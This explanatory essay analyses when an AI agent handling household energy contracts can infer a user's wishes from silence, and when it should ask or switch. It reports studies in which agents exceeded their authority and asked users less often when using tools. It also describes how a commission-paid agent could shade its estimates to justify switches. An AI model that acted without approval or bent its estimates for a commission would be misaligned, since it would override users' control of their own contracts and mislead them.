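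Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot could learn people's preferences from the state in which they leave things. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room, yet the vase is intact. The robot simulates what she might have done before it arrived and concludes that she probably cares about keeping the vase intact. The method worked in simple simulated rooms. In another test, the robot inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked.

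With this method, a longer undisturbed period counts as stronger evidence. That is right for the vase, because keeping it whole takes care. If a careless person has a 5% chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, it has only a 5% chance of surviving 60 crossings. But keeping an electricity contract takes no care. If a household with no attachment to its supplier has a 5% chance of leaving each year, it has a 77% chance of still being with that supplier after five years.

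In one of the tests, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so she had never needed to avoid it and the robot learned almost nothing about whether she cared about it. In another, a toy train moved along its track by itself, and the robot correctly attached no importance to its position. A variable tariff resembles both, because the household seldom deals with it and the supplier changes the price without any action by the household. A program that took this into account would learn very little from five years of inaction.

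The agent would still have to be careful about what it did next. The robot that had learned nothing about the distant vase walked straight through it. An agent could make a similar mistake if it had no evidence that its user liked a supplier and assumed the user would be happy to lose it.

The robot also knew exactly how its simulated world worked, whereas an agent may not know how often a user has considered a contract. Shah and colleagues found that assuming too long a history could mislead the robot. If it assumed that Alice had taken 100 steps to collect only two apples, it could infer that she didn't want them much, when she had only just started. An agent makes a similar mistake if it counts five years on a tariff as 60 monthly decisions to stay.

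The researchers noticed that preferences inferred this way usually favour leaving everything as it is, while the user's instructions usually require some change. They added the two, with a weight on the instructions, but suggested that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

More recent systems have richer evidence. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a robot receives a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple" and several examples of the user's past behaviour. It needs more than one because a single example rarely shows which habit matters. A household that has never changed its contract gives an agent no such examples.

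### When watching fails, and what intervening adds

Biechy, Li and colleagues asked in *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026) whether an observer can at least detect that a user is biased. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, finds out whether it went well, and learns from the result. The observer sees the picks but not the results.

Suppose the options are energy suppliers, and the user notices only 75% of the good months and mistakes 15% of the bad months for good ones. A supplier that is good in 60% of months will then seem good in

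0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 51%

of them. Now imagine an unbiased user whose supplier really is good in 51% of months. Both users start with the same beliefs, have the same chance of a month that seems good, and learn the same lesson from it. The probabilities of their next picks are therefore the same too, and so on for as long as anyone watches. No method that uses only the picks can beat a coin toss at telling them apart. In the researchers' simulations, statistical classifiers were right 50% of the time.

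This proof covers a bias that stays the same whatever the user believes. Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which a user who is already convinced that an option is good tends to interpret its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck with a worse option for ever. Nobody has yet proved whether watching alone can reveal this bias, but the researchers proved that intervening can reveal it under certain conditions. If the observer makes the favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it.

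In simulations, the observer needed about 16 rounds to separate the two types well if it could dictate the user's picks, and 27 if it could only respond to them. Unbiased users suffered an average of 16 deliberate failures in the first case and about 10 in the second. The researchers did not test the method on people. They say 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real life, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test can also fail completely on a fixed bias, for example if the user never mistakes a bad result for a good one.

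The study therefore doesn't show that asking users a question will reveal what they want. Its users also make a fresh choice in every round, unlike many households. Its lesson for household contracts is that an observer may need to change something that the two kinds of user would respond to differently. An honest offer can do this without harming anyone. Ofgem's letters did this, and they revealed more about why people stayed than years of billing records had.

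### How much a silence is worth

Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, considered silence in systems that learn from people's ratings. Statisticians often treat missing answers as if they had gone missing at random. In this model, not answering is a choice, and the chance that someone responds is

*U*(respond) / (*U*(respond) + *U*(don't respond))

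where each *U* is how worthwhile that course seems to the person. An angry customer may think a complaint well worth writing, while a mildly pleased one can't be bothered. Silence is evidence of an opinion only if people with different opinions respond at different rates.

To illustrate how much an agent could learn, suppose it starts with a 30% chance that its user stays because they prefer their current plan and a 70% chance that friction is the reason. It sends a clear offer of a better plan. Assume that 35% of users held back by friction accept and that users who prefer their plan never reply. Ofgem's first trial suggests a similar acceptance rate. Its letters raised switching by about 24 percentage points, which is roughly 35% of the friction group if that group makes up 70% of customers.

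If the agent hears nothing, Bayes' rule gives

chance of preference = 0.30 × 1 / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.65) = 40%

A second silence raises it to 50%. After two ignored offers, the agent might as well toss a coin.

Even that calculation overstates how much the second silence reveals, because it treats the two silences as independent. In the Medicare records, about a third of the variation in attention came from lasting differences between people. Suppose half of the users held back by friction never open the agent's messages, and the other half accept each offer 70% of the time. The first silence still raises the chance that the user's inaction reflects a preference to 40%, but the second raises it only to 44%. Further ignored offers can't raise it above 46%, because people who never open messages will ignore every offer.

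Now suppose the message has a "keep my plan" button. If 60% of users who prefer their plan would click it, but only 5% of other users would, a click raises the probability that a user prefers the plan from 30% to 84%, making it much stronger evidence than any number of ignored emails.

| What the agent observes | Chance if the user prefers the plan | Chance if friction is the reason | Chance of preference afterwards |
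|---|---|---|---|
| One silence, no button | 100% | 65% | 40% |
| Two silences, unrelated | 100% | 42% | 50% |
| Two silences, half never open messages | 100% | 55% | 44% |
| A click on "keep my plan" | 60% | 5% | 84% |
| One silence, with the button | 40% | 60% | 22% |

In the last row, the button reverses the meaning of silence because most contented users would now have clicked it. A user who says nothing is therefore more likely than before to be someone held back by friction. To interpret silence, an agent has to consider which answers the user could have given, and how easily.

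An agent with many users could measure some of these rates by sending different messages to randomly chosen people. It would have more trouble estimating the initial 30%, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that records of behaviour alone cannot supply this kind of assumption. Asking some users directly would help, although those who answer may differ from those who don't.

An agent can also stop itself from learning. Nasraoui and Shafto point out that a system that shows people only what it expects them to like can discover its mistakes about the items it showed, but not about those it hid. If an agent decides after two unanswered offers that its user is content and stops making offers, it will probably never find out if it was wrong.

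### Leaving, asking and switching

After one silence, the agent in the example assigns a 60% probability to friction being the reason. It can leave the plan alone, ask again, or switch without an answer. Suppose a switch is worth £300 to a user held back by friction, and asking takes £5 worth of any user's time. Switching a user who prefers the present plan might cost them £500 if they lose a specialist or an old fixed price that they can't get back, or £100 if they can undo the switch with a few irritating phone calls.

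value of switching = 0.60 × £300 − 0.40 × cost of a wrong switch

value of asking = 0.60 × 0.35 × £300 − £5 = £58

| Action | If a wrong switch costs £500 | If a wrong switch costs £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the plan alone | £0 | £0 |
| Ask | £58 | £58 |
| Switch without an answer | −£20 | £140 |

In this example, switching is better than asking whenever a wrong switch costs less than £305. A smaller saving makes both options less attractive. If the saving is £50, asking is worth only £5.50, and if the saving is below about £24, asking isn't worth the interruption.

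Asking is worth less than switching in the £100 column because most users don't answer. If the agent asked in a way that got 80% of the users held back by friction to answer, asking would be worth £139, almost exactly as much as switching. Sending the same message again may be worth much less than £58. If half of the users held back by friction never open messages, only about 16% of those who ignored the first message would accept the second, and asking again would be worth £24. A text or a spoken question would probably work better than another email.

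Timing may matter too. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 students and professionals about invented situations in which an assistant offers unrequested help. They accepted correct help only 27% of the time when it competed with what they were doing, but 98% of the time when the assistant did the work during idle time, even though that work needed correcting the next morning. An agent could compare tariffs overnight and raise the subject when its user sits down to pay bills.

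### What the sum leaves out

In the £100 case, the agent isn't entitled to switch without an answer, even though the calculation favours doing so by a wide margin. Out of every 100 such users, 40 would lose a plan they preferred without having agreed to anything. Many people might accept those odds if an agent explained them, but the contract is theirs, so they should decide whether to take the risk.

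The figures also depend on the preferences the agent is unsure about. If it had started with a 70% chance that the user preferred their current company, instead of 30%, the same silence would have left switching worth −£13 in the £100 case. The harm from a wrong switch is just as hard to know. A user who spent years learning one company's website may hate losing it far more than an agent would guess.

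A designer could try to account for permission by having the agent treat acting without it as a cost of, say, £200. The agent would then leave the £300 user alone, but a saving of £1,000 would outweigh the penalty. Some people would welcome that, while others want a say over their own contracts however large the saving. An agent can't tell from a user's silence which kind of user it has.

Researchers have begun to write stricter rules for software agents. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an agent may act only if every claim it relies on meets one of three conditions:

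- what the agent has seen shows that the claim is true
- the user has settled the question or expressly approved the action
- the agent tells the user about the claim while the action can still be undone.

Suppose an agent wants to switch a household to a cheaper supplier. It can read the contract to check for an exit fee, but it can't learn from the contract whether the household minds leaving. It must either ask the household and get an answer, or switch and tell the household in time to cancel. Switching first protects only households that read the message. The proposal draws on American agency law, under which an agent ordinarily has no authority to act on an instruction that the agent should realise has conflicting interpretations.

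*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which describes a system for customer-service agents, has a stricter rule about what an answer covers. A user who explains why they might cancel a booking has not given the agent permission to cancel it. A confirmation covers one exact action, once, and any change in the terms requires a new confirmation. By this rule, approval of an energy deal at £1,100 doesn't extend to the same deal at £1,150.

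Acting without approval may also reduce the user's trust in the agent, an effect the sum omits. Oh and colleagues showed 30 participants a week of messages from an assistant that could book revision sessions for a language class. The imaginary user had told the assistant to always get confirmation first. When it booked a session without asking, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, although the booking caused no conflict. When an assistant asked first, then booked without asking, then asked again, trust was 4.43 at the start but only 3.43 at the end.

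The participants were judging a story, and the assistant in it had broken an explicit rule. Trust might fall less if the user had never said anything about confirmation. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a switch only by whether it saved money, because a user who dismisses the agent after one unapproved switch also loses its help with every other bill.

If the user has given permission, the agent can use the same sum to decide whether a deal is good enough to act on, and whether it is unsure enough to ask first.

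### The agent's own mistakes

The calculation assumes that the agent is right about the £300. Suppose that, even for users held back by friction, the agent misreads the contract in one switch in ten, and the switch costs the user £100 instead. In the £100 case, the value of switching falls from £140 to £116. The value of asking falls from £58 to £50, or by less if users spot some of the mistakes before they agree.

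An agent that searches hundreds of tariffs for the largest saving will probably make more mistakes than its average accuracy suggests. If it overlooks an exit fee or a discount the user would lose, the deal looks better than it is and moves up the list. The agent should therefore check the most attractive deals most carefully.

An agent may also misjudge whether to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks. It included matched pairs of scenarios that usually differed in only one feature, such as whether the user had asked for the action or whether it could be undone. Every model was less willing to take an action the user had not requested, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible had a smaller effect, of 17 to 63 points.

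Those figures come from models judging an action someone else had proposed. When Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with software tools, every model asked the user less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear, and newer models may behave differently. But a designer can't assume that an agent that gives cautious answers in a test will ask the user in practice.

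Three of the models followed explicit written rules with 97% to 100% accuracy, which is a good argument for clear standing instructions. An agent told "ask before leaving any supplier" is much more likely to ask than one that has to work out whether its user would mind.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests agents with a simulated user who, somewhat like an inattentive household, is busy, doesn't watch the agent, and replies only when the agent writes. Pochampally reports that agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they had asked first. The agents that asked may have been more careful, so the figures don't prove that asking prevented overreach.

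Even an agent that asks about preferences may ask too early. *ACCORD* (2026) tests shopping and travel agents with simulated users whose preferences develop during the conversation. Someone booking a flight, for example, may not realise they want checked luggage until they see a fare that includes it. The agents coped fairly well with preferences the user had forgotten to mention. They did much worse when a preference formed part-way through or when the user had to give up something unavailable. The strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Prompting the models to think about their uncertainty didn't help.

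Households may not know what they would mind losing until they see a specific offer, so an agent should show them the actual deal before treating their answer to a general question as settled.

### The agent's incentives

Like the auto-switching services, a company that runs an AI agent may profit from switches that don't help the user. Suppose the company earns a £40 commission on every switch. In the £500 case, switching without the user's answer costs the user an average of £20, but the company still earns £40.

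The agent could justify the switch without lying about the deal. At a cost of £500, switching becomes worthwhile for the user once the chance of friction passes 62.5%. An agent that estimated this chance at 63% instead of 60% could therefore show a small expected benefit, and nobody could prove from one silent user that 63% was wrong. A company paid by the user's present supplier could lower the estimate instead and conclude that the user was loyal.

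A second AI model might not catch an agent that acts without the approval its user wanted. When Oh and colleagues had AI models rate how far users would trust various assistants, the models gave high scores for competent work and penalized unapproved actions fairly lightly. The best assistant matched its user's preferred level of independence only about half the time, but still scored well over 4 out of 5 on some aspects of trust.

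Disclosing the commission would alert the user but leave the incentive in place. A flat fee like Flipper's would remove it, although a company with a guaranteed fee has less reason to search hard. Whoever pays, the company should record the estimate behind each decision and later compare it with what users say when asked. It could then discover, for example, that it had told its agent to assume friction held back 63% of silent users when most of them liked their plan.
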